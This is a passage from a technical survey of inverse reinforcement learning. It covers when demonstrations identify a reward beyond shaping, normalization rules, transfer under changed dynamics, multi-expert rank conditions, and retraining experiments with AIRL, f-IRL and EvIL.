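Kang argues that in IQ-Learn this selection comes from the penalty and does not identify the true reward. The squared penalty is the only term in the exact objective that varies within a shaping class. More demonstrations improve the estimate of the expert's policy, but they do not show which member of the class the expert was optimizing.

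### Experts who never take some actions

Where ρ is zero, the second condition also allows a reward below ∇Ω̄(ρ) plus the shaping term, because the learner can't visit those state-action pairs less often. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that this is the only extra freedom when there are no safety constraints. In that case, a reward explains the expert exactly when it is a subgradient of Ω̄ at ρ_E, plus a shaping term, minus a non-negative amount on each pair the expert never visits.

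For example, an expert might choose between two actions whose true rewards are 0 and 2. If the policy penalty is half the sum of the squared probabilities, the expert always picks the second action. Any reward that puts the second action at least 1 above the first explains this behaviour equally well, so the learner can infer only that the gap is at least 1. With an entropy penalty, the expert picks the actions with probabilities of about 0.12 and 0.88, and the learner can infer from the exact probabilities that the gap is 2.

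Because entropy is a steep regularizer, no finite reward makes an expert's policy exactly optimal if the expert never takes some action. The preferred action has probability 0.99 when the reward gap is 4.6, and 0.999 when it is 6.9. Without a cost penalty, IRL applied to a deterministic expert therefore has no solution, and the gap keeps growing as long as training continues.

A cost penalty stops this growth only if it limits the rewards of unused actions. The chi-squared penalty on the expert's data alone leaves those rewards unlimited because it gives unused actions zero weight. GAIL's penalty limits them by requiring every reward to be positive. Suppose the expert always picks the first of two actions. With GAIL's penalty and an entropy weight of 1, the learner's probability p of picking the first action satisfies p² = 1 − p², so p is about 0.71. The rewards are 0.88 for the first action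 and practically zero for the second.

With an entropy weight of 0.01, the learner almost never picks the second action, but the gap is still log 2, or about 0.69. The reward therefore doesn't become constant, although it would if the expert used both actions. If the weight is exactly zero and the learner matches the expert, any positive reward up to log 2 for the second action satisfies both conditions. Neither policy then samples that action, which is also why the plain network was wrong about the unused arms in Jeon and colleagues' sparse bandit.

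For a state the expert never reaches, the demonstrations only limit how attractive it can be. Its rewards must not make a detour worthwhile.

### Choosing one reward explicitly

The behaviour can't determine the potential, but a researcher can fix it with a rule, called a normalization. The next table applies six normalizations to the two-room building with γ = 0.5. The expert starts in the left room. At each step, it stays where it is with probability 0.75 in the left room and 0.5 in the right room. The policy penalty is entropy with a weight of 1.

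| Rule | Left, stay | Left, cross | Right, stay | Right, cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log action probabilities | −0.29 | −1.39 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Smallest squares, discounted visits | 0.29 | −0.55 | −0.37 | −0.63 |
| Smallest squares, long-run visits | 0.35 | −0.65 | −0.15 | −0.25 |
| Crossing is worth 0 | 0.87 | 0 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Staying is worth 0 | 0 | −1.50 | 0 | 0.41 |
| The two actions average 0 | 0.51 | −0.51 | 0.04 | −0.04 |

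With the entropy bonus, the expert's policy is the only optimum under each of the six rewards. But the rewards differ even in which action has the higher reward in the right room. Staying there has a reward 0.23 higher than crossing when crossing is set to 0, but 0.41 lower when staying is set to 0.

The rules that fix the value of one action come from econometrics, where economists call it the anchor action. Kang gives a proof, credited to Magnac and Thesmar in 2002, that a known reward for one action in every state determines all the others. Suppose that crossing is worth 0. Since log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), the Bellman equation for crossing gives

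V(s) = γ E[V(s′)] − log π_E(cross|s).

In the two-room building, this means V(left) = 0.5 V(right) + 1.39 and V(right) = 0.5 V(left) + 0.69, so V(left) is 2.31 and V(right) is 1.85. The reward for staying in the left room is then log 0.75 + 2.31 − 0.5 × 2.31 = 0.87. The same calculation works for any number of states, as long as the learner knows or can estimate the dynamics.

Kang calls the anchor a normalization, not a restriction, because every policy the model allows still has a matching reward. For someone who wants the true reward, though, the anchor is a factual claim, since crossing and staying can't both be worth 0 to this expert. The claim is reasonable in the bus-engine problem, where the manager knows what a new engine costs, but harder to defend for a driver or a surgeon.

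Belomestny and colleagues choose the reward with the smallest average square, which requires no knowledge of any payoff. They weight the pairs by the expert's long-run visits, without discounting, whereas IQ-Learn's penalty uses discounted visits. The second and third rows of the table show that this choice alone changes the reward. The long-run weights make the analysis easier because averaging a function over the next state then can't increase its average square. The smallest reward is therefore unique, and errors in the estimated policy do not grow when the learner projects them onto it. They present this reward as a canonical representative of the class, not as the expert's true reward.

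*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) introduces a more general rule. The user chooses action weights μ(a|s) and a target g(s) for each state, and requires

Σₐ μ(a|s) r(s,a) = g(s).

Putting all the weight on one action gives an anchor, which can differ from state to state. Equal weights and a target of 0 give the last row of the table. The method, GenPQR, first trains a classifier to estimate the expert's action probabilities. It then uses regression to estimate the Q-function of the policy μ for the reward log π_E − g. To get the normalized reward, it subtracts from this Q-function its average under μ in each state, then adds g.

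This flexibility lets data replace some of the assumptions. If a separate dataset records the outcomes people obtained in each state while following the same policy, the user can set μ to that policy and g to the average outcome. For example, a medical researcher could define rewards relative to the historical results of standard care. In the experiments, GenPQR recovered rewards more accurately than its predecessor, DeepPQR, and remained accurate as the number of actions grew. DeepPQR requires one fixed anchor action with plenty of data.

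The reward log π_E is enough to compare policies in the same environment, because shaping leaves differences in return unchanged. Correct normalization is necessary when the discount factor or the dynamics change, or when someone wants to interpret the reward values themselves.

### When the assumed policy regularizer is wrong

All six rewards in the table depend on the assumption that the expert optimizes an entropy bonus. A good fit is no evidence for this assumption, because under the entropy model the reward log π perfectly explains any policy that gives every action positive probability. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* points out that this reward remains well defined when the model is wrong, but may not be the one the agent was pursuing.

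Suppose the expert who chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 knows which is better, but is distracted 40% of the time and then picks at random. The expert picks the better action with probability 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, so an entropy-based learner infers a reward gap of 1.39, whether the true gap is 0.01 or 100. If the expert makes one trivial and one vital decision this way, the learner infers the same gap for both, and a robot that later used the learned reward to trade one off against the other would not favor the vital one.

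An unnoticed constraint causes a similar error. In another example from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, the true rewards are again 0 and 2 and the expert does maximize entropy along with reward, but a safety rule caps the probability of the second action at 3/4, and the expert picks it that often. A learner that doesn't know about the rule infers a reward gap of log 3, or about 1.10. Once the rule no longer applies, a policy trained on this inferred reward still picks the second action 75% of the time, although the expert would pick it 88% of the time. A learner that knows about the rule infers only that the gap is at least 1.10, which is weaker but correct.

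Even when the softmax formula is right, it has more than one interpretation. Economists obtain the same formula by assuming that the decision-maker has no taste for randomness but receives a private random bonus for each action at each step. Kang proves that the two models predict exactly the same behaviour from the same reward when the bonuses have a suitable Gumbel distribution. A robot using that reward should keep the entropy bonus if the expert valued randomness, but if the expert was responding to private circumstances that the robot doesn't share, it should drop the entropy bonus and always take the action with the highest expected return.

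Restricting the possible rewards makes the regularizer testable. Suppose the better of two actions has a reward 1 unit higher in one situation and 2 units higher in another, and neither action affects what happens next. The entropy model predicts that the log-odds of choosing the better action are twice as large in the second situation. An expert who chooses it with probability 0.8 in both situations contradicts the model, whatever weight the learner gives to entropy.

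## When a recovered reward works under different dynamics

A shaping term contains an average over next states, so it cancels only under one transition law. Suppose a learner recovers the true reward plus a shaping term for the old dynamics, and someone then trains a policy on that reward under new dynamics. The term splits into two parts:

γ E_old[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) = ( γ E_new[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) ) + γ ( E_old[Φ(s′)] − E_new[Φ(s′)] ).

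The first part is a shaping term for the new dynamics and does not affect the optimal policy. The second part is an unintended reward, such as the 5 that the robot in the two-room building gets each time it pushes at the locked door.

The optimal policy stays the same if a change in dynamics moves the same amount of probability from one next state to another after every action in every state, because the unintended reward is then a constant.

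### What a steep policy regularizer guarantees

For Shannon entropy with weight λ, Cao and colleagues proved an exact result about a single expert. Take any policy that gives every action some probability, and any function V of the state. Exactly one reward makes that policy optimal with V as its soft value:

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)].

Only V can be chosen freely, and changing it adds a shaping term to the reward. Skalse and colleagues obtained the same result. In 2023 Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extended it to every steep policy regularizer. They showed that if the policy can reach every state, the rewards that explain the expert are exactly those that differ from the true reward by a shaping term.

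A regularizer is steep if its gradient grows without bound as an action's probability goes to zero. Moving a little probability onto an unused action then lowers the penalty at an unlimited rate, while the expected Q-value changes at a finite rate, so the optimal policy gives every action positive probability. In the Tsallis family, the gradient for an action with probability p is kq p^(q−1)/(q − 1). As p goes to zero, this goes to minus infinity if q is below 1 and to zero if q is above 1. Shannon entropy, the limit at q = 1, and the Tsallis penalty with q = 1/2 are steep, but the Tsallis penalty with q = 2 is not.

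Without steepness, rewards that differ by more than shaping can lead to the same expert policy. In the earlier example with true rewards of 0 and 2 and a penalty of half the sum of squared probabilities, the learner can infer only that the second action's reward is at least 1 higher than the first's. Suppose it settles on a gap of 1, and new dynamics then add 1.5 to the value of what follows the first action. Under the true reward, the second action is now better by 0.5, so the expert would pick it with probability 0.75. Under the learned reward, it is worse by 0.5, so a new policy trained on that reward would pick it with probability 0.25.

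### Why the reward must be right up to a constant

A reward that is correct up to shaping works in the original environment. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that a learned reward transfers exactly to all nearby dynamics only if the learner recovers it up to an added constant. They later restated the condition for any full-dimensional set of transition laws, meaning a set that contains some law and all sufficiently small changes to it.

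The split at the start of this section gives a short argument for this. If the dynamics change for only one state-action pair, so that a small probability δ moves from next state x to next state y, the unintended reward is γδ(Φ(x) − Φ(y)) on that pair and zero everywhere else. A nonzero reward there changes the optimal policy if the robot can reach the state and has another action in it, so the policy stays optimal only if Φ(x) = Φ(y). Repeating the argument for every y shows that Φ must be constant, and a constant Φ adds only a constant to the reward.

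Shaping leaves n numbers undetermined, one per state. Only one of them, a constant added to the reward, is harmless. A single expert can't determine the other n − 1 if the reward is unrestricted, so the learner needs either a restriction on the reward or experts in different environments.

### Restricting the reward to states

A common restriction is to let the reward depend only on the state. If two such rewards differ by shaping with a potential Φ, the shaping term γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) must be the same for every action in a state, so the average of Φ over next states can't depend on the action. If only constant functions have this property, one expert is enough to identify the reward up to a constant.

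We can check this by subtracting each action's transition matrix from that of the first action and stacking the differences. The resulting matrix must have rank n − 1. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) credit this condition to Cao and colleagues. The two-room building meets it because, from the left room, one action leads to the left room and the other to the right room, which forces Φ to be equal in both.

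The true reward must also belong to the class. Suppose γ = 0.5, the entropy weight is 1, and the expert again stays with probability 0.75 in the left room and 0.5 in the right. Under a state-only reward, the left-room behaviour implies that the left room is worth 2.2 more than the right, but the right-room behaviour implies that the two are worth the same. No state-only reward explains this expert, so the learner can at least detect that the true reward is outside the class.

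Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a more general test for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. If no nonzero combination of the features is a shaping term under the expert's dynamics, the reward can be identified exactly with a steep regularizer. Not even an additive constant is left undetermined, because a class that contains constant rewards fails the test.

### Experts in different dynamics

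The alternative is to observe experts who share a reward but act under different transition laws, P₁ and P₂. Each expert's policy determines the reward up to shaping under that expert's dynamics, so the reward remains ambiguous only up to terms that count as shaping under both P₁ and P₂.

Suppose one robot acts in the open building and another in a copy with the door locked, and each starts sometimes in the left room and sometimes in the right. When the door is locked, both actions have the same outcome, so any shaping term adds equal amounts to them. In the open building, a shaping term adds equal amounts to staying and crossing only if Φ is constant. The two robots together therefore identify the reward up to a constant. If the true reward is 1 for staying in the left room and 0 otherwise, the robot in the locked building chooses to stay when in the left room with probability 0.73. The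 shaped reward, with 1 for staying and 5 for crossing, would make that probability 0.02.

For the general test, let M be a matrix with one row per state-action pair and one column per state, whose entry is 1 if the column's state is the current state and 0 otherwise, minus γP(s′|s,a). Shaping terms are the combinations of its columns. Rolland and colleagues prove that two experts identify the reward up to a constant exactly when

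rank [ M₁  M₂ ] = 2n − 1.

Each matrix contributes n dimensions, and the only dimension they always share is the constants, so the required rank is 2n − 1. Cao and colleagues gave an equivalent condition that was hard to check. Rolland and colleagues found the required rank of 35 in all 100 of their random trials with 18 states. The rank condition also held in a 100-square grid where the experts differed only in how often their moves didn't go as intended. Two experts in the same environment with different discount factors can also suffice, under the same test as for state-only rewards.

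Rolland and colleagues say that their results for entropy extend to any strongly convex penalty. The experts must also give every action some probability, because half the sum of squares is strongly convex, yet the size of the gap in the example above still can't be recovered with it.

Adding demonstrators in the same environment doesn't remove the ambiguity from reward shaping, because a shaping term shifts every policy's return equally and so doesn't change how far any demonstrator falls short of optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses several imperfect demonstrators, a known limit on how far each falls short, and no policy regularizer. Each added demonstrator can only shrink the set of possible rewards, but a constant reward always remains in it.

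### Transfer without identification

Some features of an environment are beyond the agent's control. For example, if the weather evolves independently of what a robot does, adding any function of the weather to the reward does not change the robot's behaviour. Rolland and colleagues prove that observing any number of experts is then not enough to identify the reward, even if the weather follows different laws in different environments.

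The same independence can make the ambiguity about the reward harmless. Every reward compatible with two experts works in a given third environment exactly when observing another expert there would add no information. In a grid with 400 states, each combining a square and a wind direction, four experts acting under different wind distributions were enough for the reward to transfer to other wind distributions. Adding more experts did not narrow the set of compatible rewards.

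Rolland and colleagues give the example of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates. The model has 400 states, so identification requires a rank of 799, but two firms facing volatilities of 0.02 and 0.04 gave a rank of only 552. The recovered reward still predicted investment correctly at a volatility of 0.6. When the reward was restricted to a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and new investment, the two firms were enough to identify it exactly.

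### A wrong reward that passes the rank test

The rank condition either holds or fails, and these theorems assume that the learner knows the experts' policies exactly. A two-state example by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour shows how badly this can mislead a learner with only a finite sample. One state gives a reward of 1 whatever the agent does, and the other gives 0. The agent has two actions, a and b. The discount factor is 0.9, and the experts have an entropy bonus with weight 1.

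In the first expert's environment, either action leads to the unrewarded state with probability 0.75. In the second expert's environment, this probability is 0.25, except that choosing action a in the unrewarded state raises it by a small amount β. The rank condition holds for every β above zero.

Suppose the learner recovers the true reward with its sign reversed. The first expert's actions have no effect on what happens, so it picks them equally often under either reward. The second expert's actions have almost no effect. In the new environment, action a keeps the agent in the unpaid state, action b moves it to the paid state, and the agent never leaves the paid state. The table gives the probability of choosing a in the unpaid state when β = 0.01.

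| Environment | Optimal under the true reward | Optimal under the reversed reward |
|---|---|---|
| First expert | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Second expert | 0.498 | 0.502 |
| New environment | 0.21 | 0.96 |

Distinguishing 0.498 from 0.502 takes tens of thousands of recorded decisions in that state. With fewer, the reversed reward looks about as good as the true one, yet in the new environment it teaches the agent to stay where it earns nothing. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report a loss of about 4.81 in regularized return, or 0.48 with the factor 1 − γ included. (They print the new transition law with the choice in the paid state, which would give a loss of about 1.14. The figure of 4.81 matches the law described here.)

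### Angles between dynamics

The shaping terms for one transition law form a linear subspace of the reward space. In the two-state example, after removing constants, each expert's subspace is a line, and the two lines are almost parallel when β is small. The difference between the reversed reward and the true one lies along the first expert's line, so it is almost parallel to the second's.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure this with principal angles, which extend the angle between two lines to subspaces of higher dimension. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between directions perpendicular to those that gave the earlier angles. The first angle between two transition laws is always zero, because both subspaces contain the constants. The second is above zero exactly when the rank condition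 holds. In the example it is about 0.4 degrees at β = 0.01 and 36 degrees at β = 0.75, the largest value they allow.

Their two-expert theorem applies to a reward under which both experts are within ε̂ of optimal. Under any dynamics, a policy trained on this reward loses at most

ε = ε̂ / ( η σ sin²(θ₂/2) ),

where θ₂ is the second angle. The constant η measures how strongly curved the policy regularizer is, and σ measures how clearly an error in the reward shows up as a loss for the expert.

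The proof relies on each expert being nearly optimal, which puts the recovered reward within √(2ε̂/σ) of the true reward's shaping class for that expert's dynamics. The recovered reward is therefore in the overlap of two bands that cross at an angle of θ₂. By trigonometry, the farthest point of the overlap is √(2ε̂/σ)/sin(θ₂/2) from the true reward, ignoring constants. A reward error of size d lowers the return by at most d²/(2η). Squaring the distance gives a factor of 1/sin²(θ₂/2), which is about 11 at 36 degrees and about 100,000 at 0.4 degrees.

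For a single expert they prove a local guarantee. The loss under new dynamics P is at most

(2/η) × the larger of 2ε̂/σ and D² sin²θ_max,

where D is the largest distance between two permitted rewards and θ_max is the largest angle between the old and new dynamics. More demonstrations reduce the first quantity but not the second. A learner with two experts therefore wants their environments to differ in the second angle, whereas a learner with one expert needs a target environment for which even the largest angle is small.

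Similar transition probabilities guarantee small angles, but very different ones can also produce them. If the probability that the next state is the unrewarded one changes from 0.75 to 0.25 for every state and action, half of the probability moves, yet all the angles are zero because the change is the same in every case.

### Why the Shannon bound grows exponentially

The constant σ depends on the expert's rarest actions. If an expert takes an action once in a million steps, a moderate change in that action's reward barely changes the expert's behaviour, so the behaviour gives little information about that reward.

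Under Shannon entropy with weight τ, an action's probability shrinks exponentially with the gap between its Q-value and that of the best action. Rewards between −R and R can add up to gaps of about 2R/(1 − γ), so the two-expert bound contains the factor exp(2R/((1 − γ)τ)). It also contains the number of actions raised to the power 2 + 1/(1 − γ). Both factors grow exponentially with the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps that contribute meaningfully to the discounted return.

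Under Tsallis entropy with q = 1/2, the optimal probabilities are

π(a|s) = ( τ / (x(s) − Q(s,a)) )²,

where x(s) makes them sum to one. The probability of a bad action falls only with the square of the gap. With two actions, τ = 1 and a gap of 20, the worse action has a probability of about one in 440, compared with one in 485 million for Shannon entropy. The bound of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour then grows with the fifth power of the effective horizon instead of exponentially.

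For two actions, rewards between −1 and 1, τ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the Shannon bound is about 700,000 times the Tsallis bound. Both are too large to be useful in practice, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour stress that they cover the worst case. The difference is not a reason to assume Tsallis entropy when learning, because the assumed regularizer has to match the expert's.

### The windy gridworld

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the role of the second angle on a six-by-six grid where the agent could move in four directions. With probability β, the wind pushed the agent one square further. One expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind, both with the same β of 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 or 1. The true reward was 1 or −1 on ten random state-action pairs. Each expert supplied between 1,000 and 1,000,000 demonstrations of 100 steps, and the researchers repeated every setting with ten different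 rewards.

The learning algorithm uses dual ascent, as classic IRL does, and sums the reward updates from the two environments. To test the final reward, the researchers used it to train policies in two new environments. One had a south wind of strength 1. The other had no wind, but its four controls were rotated so that "right" moved the agent down.

Stronger wind increased the second angle, brought the learned reward closer to the true one, and improved transfer to both new environments. Transfer improved more with rotated controls. When the wind was weak, the learned reward depended heavily on its random starting values, as we would expect if the demonstrations barely constrain some directions.

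More demonstrations also helped, but the method needed a great many even though the world had only 36 squares. The reward was almost unrestricted, so the learner tried to match random variation in the demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour suggest using fewer free reward parameters.

### Choosing where the expert demonstrates

Changing the road conditions in a driving simulator is easy, but each demonstration takes a skilled person's time. In November 2026, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proposed letting the learner choose each demonstration's environment from a fixed set. It assumes that the reward is linear in known features and that the expert's entropy weight is known.

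The learner first visits each environment in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. For each environment, it then calculates how strongly the optimal policy would respond to a small change to the reward in each direction. The response is zero along shaping directions. The learner requests the next demonstration in an environment where the response is large in directions the learner has little information about.

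After this warm-up, the worst loss over the available environments falls in proportion to 1/N for N demonstrations, up to logarithmic factors. The rate depends on how many dimensions of the reward the environments can reveal together, not on how many environments there are. For an environment outside the set, the bound has an extra term for reward directions that no available environment reveals, and more demonstrations can't reduce that term.

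The experiments used random environments with 20 states and five actions. After 100 demonstrations from a set of ten environments, the researchers measured the worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments. All pairs of environments in the "uniform" sets differed by similar amounts, while the "uneven" sets included some near-duplicates and some isolated environments.

| Method | Worst loss × 100, uniform set | Worst loss × 100, uneven set |
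|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice with warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| GAIL in one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |

In the uniform sets, nearly all of the gain came from having several environments rather than from choosing among them. In the uneven sets, the choice mattered much more. With one environment, the reward from IRL did worse than reusing the cloned policy, so learning a reward had no advantage until the demonstrations came from environments with different dynamics.

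In a second test with 100 random mazes, active choice without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. The learner often chose mazes whose goals were all unreachable. In an open maze like this, the expert moves at random, which shows that all the squares it can reach are worth the same. The learner did better without the warm-up in both tests, although the theory depends on it.

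### Penalties that encode true knowledge

If a cost penalty reflects a real property of the expert's reward, it can pick the right member of the shaping class. In the two-room building with a true reward of 1 for staying left and 0 otherwise, every shaped version has more nonzero entries than the true reward. A penalty on the number of nonzero entries therefore selects the true reward, whereas minimizing the sum of squares selects 0.7, −0.4, −0.2 and −0.1. But if the true reward were the shaped one from the earlier table, 1, 5, −5 and −10, the penalty on nonzero entries would still select 1, 0, 0 and 0. That reward would fit the demonstrations just as well, even though the assumption that the true reward has few nonzero entries would be wrong.

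Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, apply this idea to rewards that change during a fixed-length episode. They choose the least complex reward that explains the expert's policy, using one of two definitions of complexity.

The first is the number of times the reward changes. At the last step, no future rewards remain, so the expert's log action probabilities give the differences in reward between actions. If the reward stayed the same over several steps, the earlier decisions provide more equations for the same unknowns, as experts with different discount factors do. The algorithm works backwards from the end and extends each period for as long as a single reward can explain the expert's behavior. Shehab and colleagues prove that this gives the smallest number of changes.

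The algorithm was tested on a five-by-five grid with 50 steps and five changes. Given the exact policy or 8 million recorded trajectories, it found all five changes. It found 3.5 on average with 1 million trajectories and 1.1 with 200,000. The estimate allows for sampling error, so when data are scarce, a simpler reward fits within the margin of error.

The second kind of complexity is the number of features needed to express the rewards at all time steps. Minimizing this number directly is hard, so Shehab and colleagues put the rewards in a matrix with one column per time step and minimize the sum of the matrix's singular values, a convex substitute for its rank. The true reward combined two features, being at home and being at water, with weights that drifted over time.

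They learned the reward in an open grid from the exact policy, then used it to train new policies in two altered grids. The table gives the log-likelihood of behaviour that is optimal for the true reward; higher is better.

| Policy | Grid with barriers | Grid with sticky squares |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the true reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Trained on the low-rank reward | −1.252 | −1.244 |
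| Old policy, reused | −1.285 | −1.302 |
| Trained on a reward from an earlier time-varying method | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| Trained on a reward that can't change over time | −1.324 | −1.328 |

The low-rank reward closed 94% of the gap between the old policy and the best one in the grid with barriers, and 73% in the sticky grid. Both alternative rewards did worse than the old policy in the grid with barriers. The unchanging reward was unlikely to do well because the true reward drifted. The earlier time-varying method correctly assumed that the weights followed a random walk, but its reward still transferred less well than the low-rank one, so a correct assumption about the reward does not by itself ensure transfer.

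## Experiments that train new policies on recovered rewards

Most of the imitation scores so far come from policies trained alongside their rewards. To test whether such a reward is useful afterwards, researchers can freeze it, train a new policy on it from random weights, and score that policy with the true reward. The new policy can train in the original environment or an altered one. With language models, researchers have instead used the recovered reward to train an existing policy further.

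### How AIRL separates the reward from its shaping

Adversarial IRL (AIRL) was designed to produce rewards that survive a change in dynamics. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave its discriminator the form

D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / ( exp f(s,a) + π(a|s) ).

The learner substitutes its own action probability π(a|s) into D and trains only the network f. The policy then trains on the reward log D − log(1 − D), which equals f(s,a) − log π(a|s). The second term is an entropy bonus with a weight of 1, so the policy step is ordinary entropy-regularized reinforcement learning on f. When the policy exactly matches the expert, f equals log π_E.

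Fu and colleagues call this reward heavily entangled with the training environment, because it pays for each action according to what the expert would have done there. They therefore split f into two networks:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γ h(s′) − h(s).

The learner keeps g as the reward and discards h, which serves as a potential. If the true reward r depends only on the state and the dynamics are deterministic, the expert's log action probabilities equal r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s). The discriminator can fit them exactly with g equal to r and h equal to V, up to constants. Without h, a reward that depends only on the state would give every action in a state the same score, and f could not fit the expert.

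The proof that no other g fits requires the dynamics to connect every pair of states through a chain of links, where two states are linked if some state can reach both in one step. By the earlier argument about state-only rewards, the potential of any other solution must then be equal at linked states, and so constant everywhere.

The argument works for deterministic dynamics but can fail when next states are random. Suppose that from each of three states, both actions lead to state 3 half of the time. The rest of the time, one action leads to state 1 and the other to state 2. All three states are linked, but the agent enters state 3 on half of its steps whatever it does, so its behaviour contains no information about the reward there. The rank test on differences between the actions' transition matrices correctly rejects this environment.

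AIRL has an entropy bonus but no explicit penalty on the size of the reward. Restricting the reward to depend only on the state is a cost penalty, like the reward classes in apprenticeship learning, and it can make imitation worse. With 50 demonstrations on HalfCheetah, the unrestricted version scored 1,840 and the state-only version scored 892.

### Retraining in the same environment

Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, wanted to learn a fixed reward rather than one that changes with the learner's policy. Their algorithm trains a policy on the current reward r(s) with an entropy bonus, compares the states the policy visits with those the expert visits, and updates the reward to bring the next policy closer to the expert.

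The method needs to know how a change in the reward affects the states that an optimal policy visits. With an entropy weight of α and deterministic dynamics, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to exp(total reward/α). Raising one state's reward slightly therefore makes trajectories more likely the more often they visit that state. It follows that the average of any quantity over trajectories changes by 1/α times the covariance between that quantity and the number of visits. Applied to an f-divergence between state distributions over T steps, this gives the gradient

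(1/αT) × cov( Σₜ h_f(ρ_E(sₜ)/ρ(sₜ)), Σₜ ∇r(sₜ) ),  with h_f(u) = f(u) − u f′(u),

where ∇r is the derivative with respect to the reward network's weights.

Suppose an agent makes one choice between two end states, the expert reaches the first with probability 0.8, and the learner reaches each with probability 0.5. For forward KL, h_f(u) is −u, which is −1.6 for the first state and −0.4 for the second. With α = 1, a gradient step of size 1 raises the first state's reward by 0.3 and lowers the second's by the same amount. When the learner matches the expert, h_f is −1 for both states, so the covariance is zero and the reward stops changing. The first state's reward is then higher than the second's by log 4, or 1.39, whereas GAIL's reward would be the same for both states.

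The formula is exact only when the environment is deterministic, because a policy controls its actions but not random transitions. On high-dimensional tasks, Ni and colleagues also mixed expert trajectories into the average, which biases the gradient but speeds up learning. They used an entropy bonus and state-only rewards, and did not explicitly penalize the reward's size.

To test the finished rewards, they trained new policies from scratch with soft actor-critic (SAC). The table shows the new policies' returns as a share of the expert's when the rewards were learned from one demonstration.

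| Source of the reward | Hopper | Walker | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| f-IRL | 0.93 | 0.88 | 1.02 | 0.82 |

Maximum-entropy IRL (2008) did about as well as f-IRL, so the choice of divergence probably matters little here. Both methods accumulate corrections to a reward, whereas GAIL's discriminator keeps re-estimating the current mismatch between the policy and the expert. Ni and colleagues also retrained on AIRL's reward for HalfCheetah and got −0.03. But a poor reward was to be expected, because their SAC-based reimplementation of AIRL reached only 19% of the expert's return during imitation.

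Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *EvIL*, reported that rewards from conventional IRL algorithms consistently failed this test. They gave a GAIL-style learner 100 expert trajectories. Its discriminator took only states as input and had a gradient penalty, and they trained the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a successor to TRPO. Their stated objective has no entropy bonus. When they trained new policies on the final reward in the same environment, the policies ended with a negative return on Ant and plateaued below the expert's level on Hopper, Walker and Humanoid. Jeon and colleagues' retraining test had also failed on MuJoCo.

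*EvIL* attributes this to GAIL's small policy steps. Classic IRL trains a policy to convergence on every candidate reward, so its final reward has in effect already passed the retraining test. GAIL updates its policy gradually, so its discriminator only has to be accurate for the current policy, which is fairly competent by the end of training. By then the discriminator may have lost what it learned about weak early policies, so its reward may be inaccurate for a new policy, which also starts out weak.

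Sapora and colleagues propose three remedies, which they combine under the name IRL++:

- The discriminator trains on trajectories from all earlier versions of the policy, which the learner keeps in a buffer.
- Five policies train in parallel, each with its own discriminator, and the reward is the average of the five discriminators' outputs.
- From time to time, a policy restarts from random weights, so that the discriminators keep seeing beginners. The restarts become rarer as training goes on.

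They measured the correlation between the recovered and true rewards on states the learner visited. Their full version also includes a squared penalty on the reward network, but they list its weight as zero.

| Version | One policy | Five policies |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional IRL | −0.02 | 0.14 |
| Conventional IRL with a buffer | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Conventional IRL with restarts | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Full version | 0.41 | 0.67 |
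| Full version without the buffer | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Full version without restarts | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Restarts made the biggest difference. With five policies, they brought conventional IRL almost to the level of the full version. The effects of the remedies are not additive, since the full version without restarts did worse than conventional IRL with only a buffer. The results for one policy have standard errors of around 0.1, which is too large to rank the better versions. A bigger reward network did not help conventional IRL, so a lack of capacity was probably not the problem.

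New policies trained on the IRL++ reward did much better, but they learned slowly on Walker and Ant. Shaping does not affect an IRL objective, so the recovered reward may not be easy to learn from. Sapora and colleagues therefore add a second stage that searches for a helpful potential Φ. In each generation, it tries 64 random variations of Φ, trains a new policy with each, and moves Φ towards the variations under which the policies learned fastest. The complete method, EvIL, matched or beat the expert on Hopper and Humanoid, and scored thousands of points more than conventional IRL on Ant.

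The search ran for 300 generations, or 19,200 partial training runs, so it is practical only with a simulator that needs little compute. It also shows a limit of the theory, since a learner with limited training may find a good policy under one reward in a shaping class but not under another.

### Retraining under changed dynamics

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on small random environments with 16 states and four actions, in which only one state had a reward. When the learned reward depended only on the state, AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant, and a policy trained on it under new transition probabilities was optimal. When the learned reward also depended on the action, AIRL recovered a shaped reward, and the policy trained on it under the new probabilities was barely better than random.

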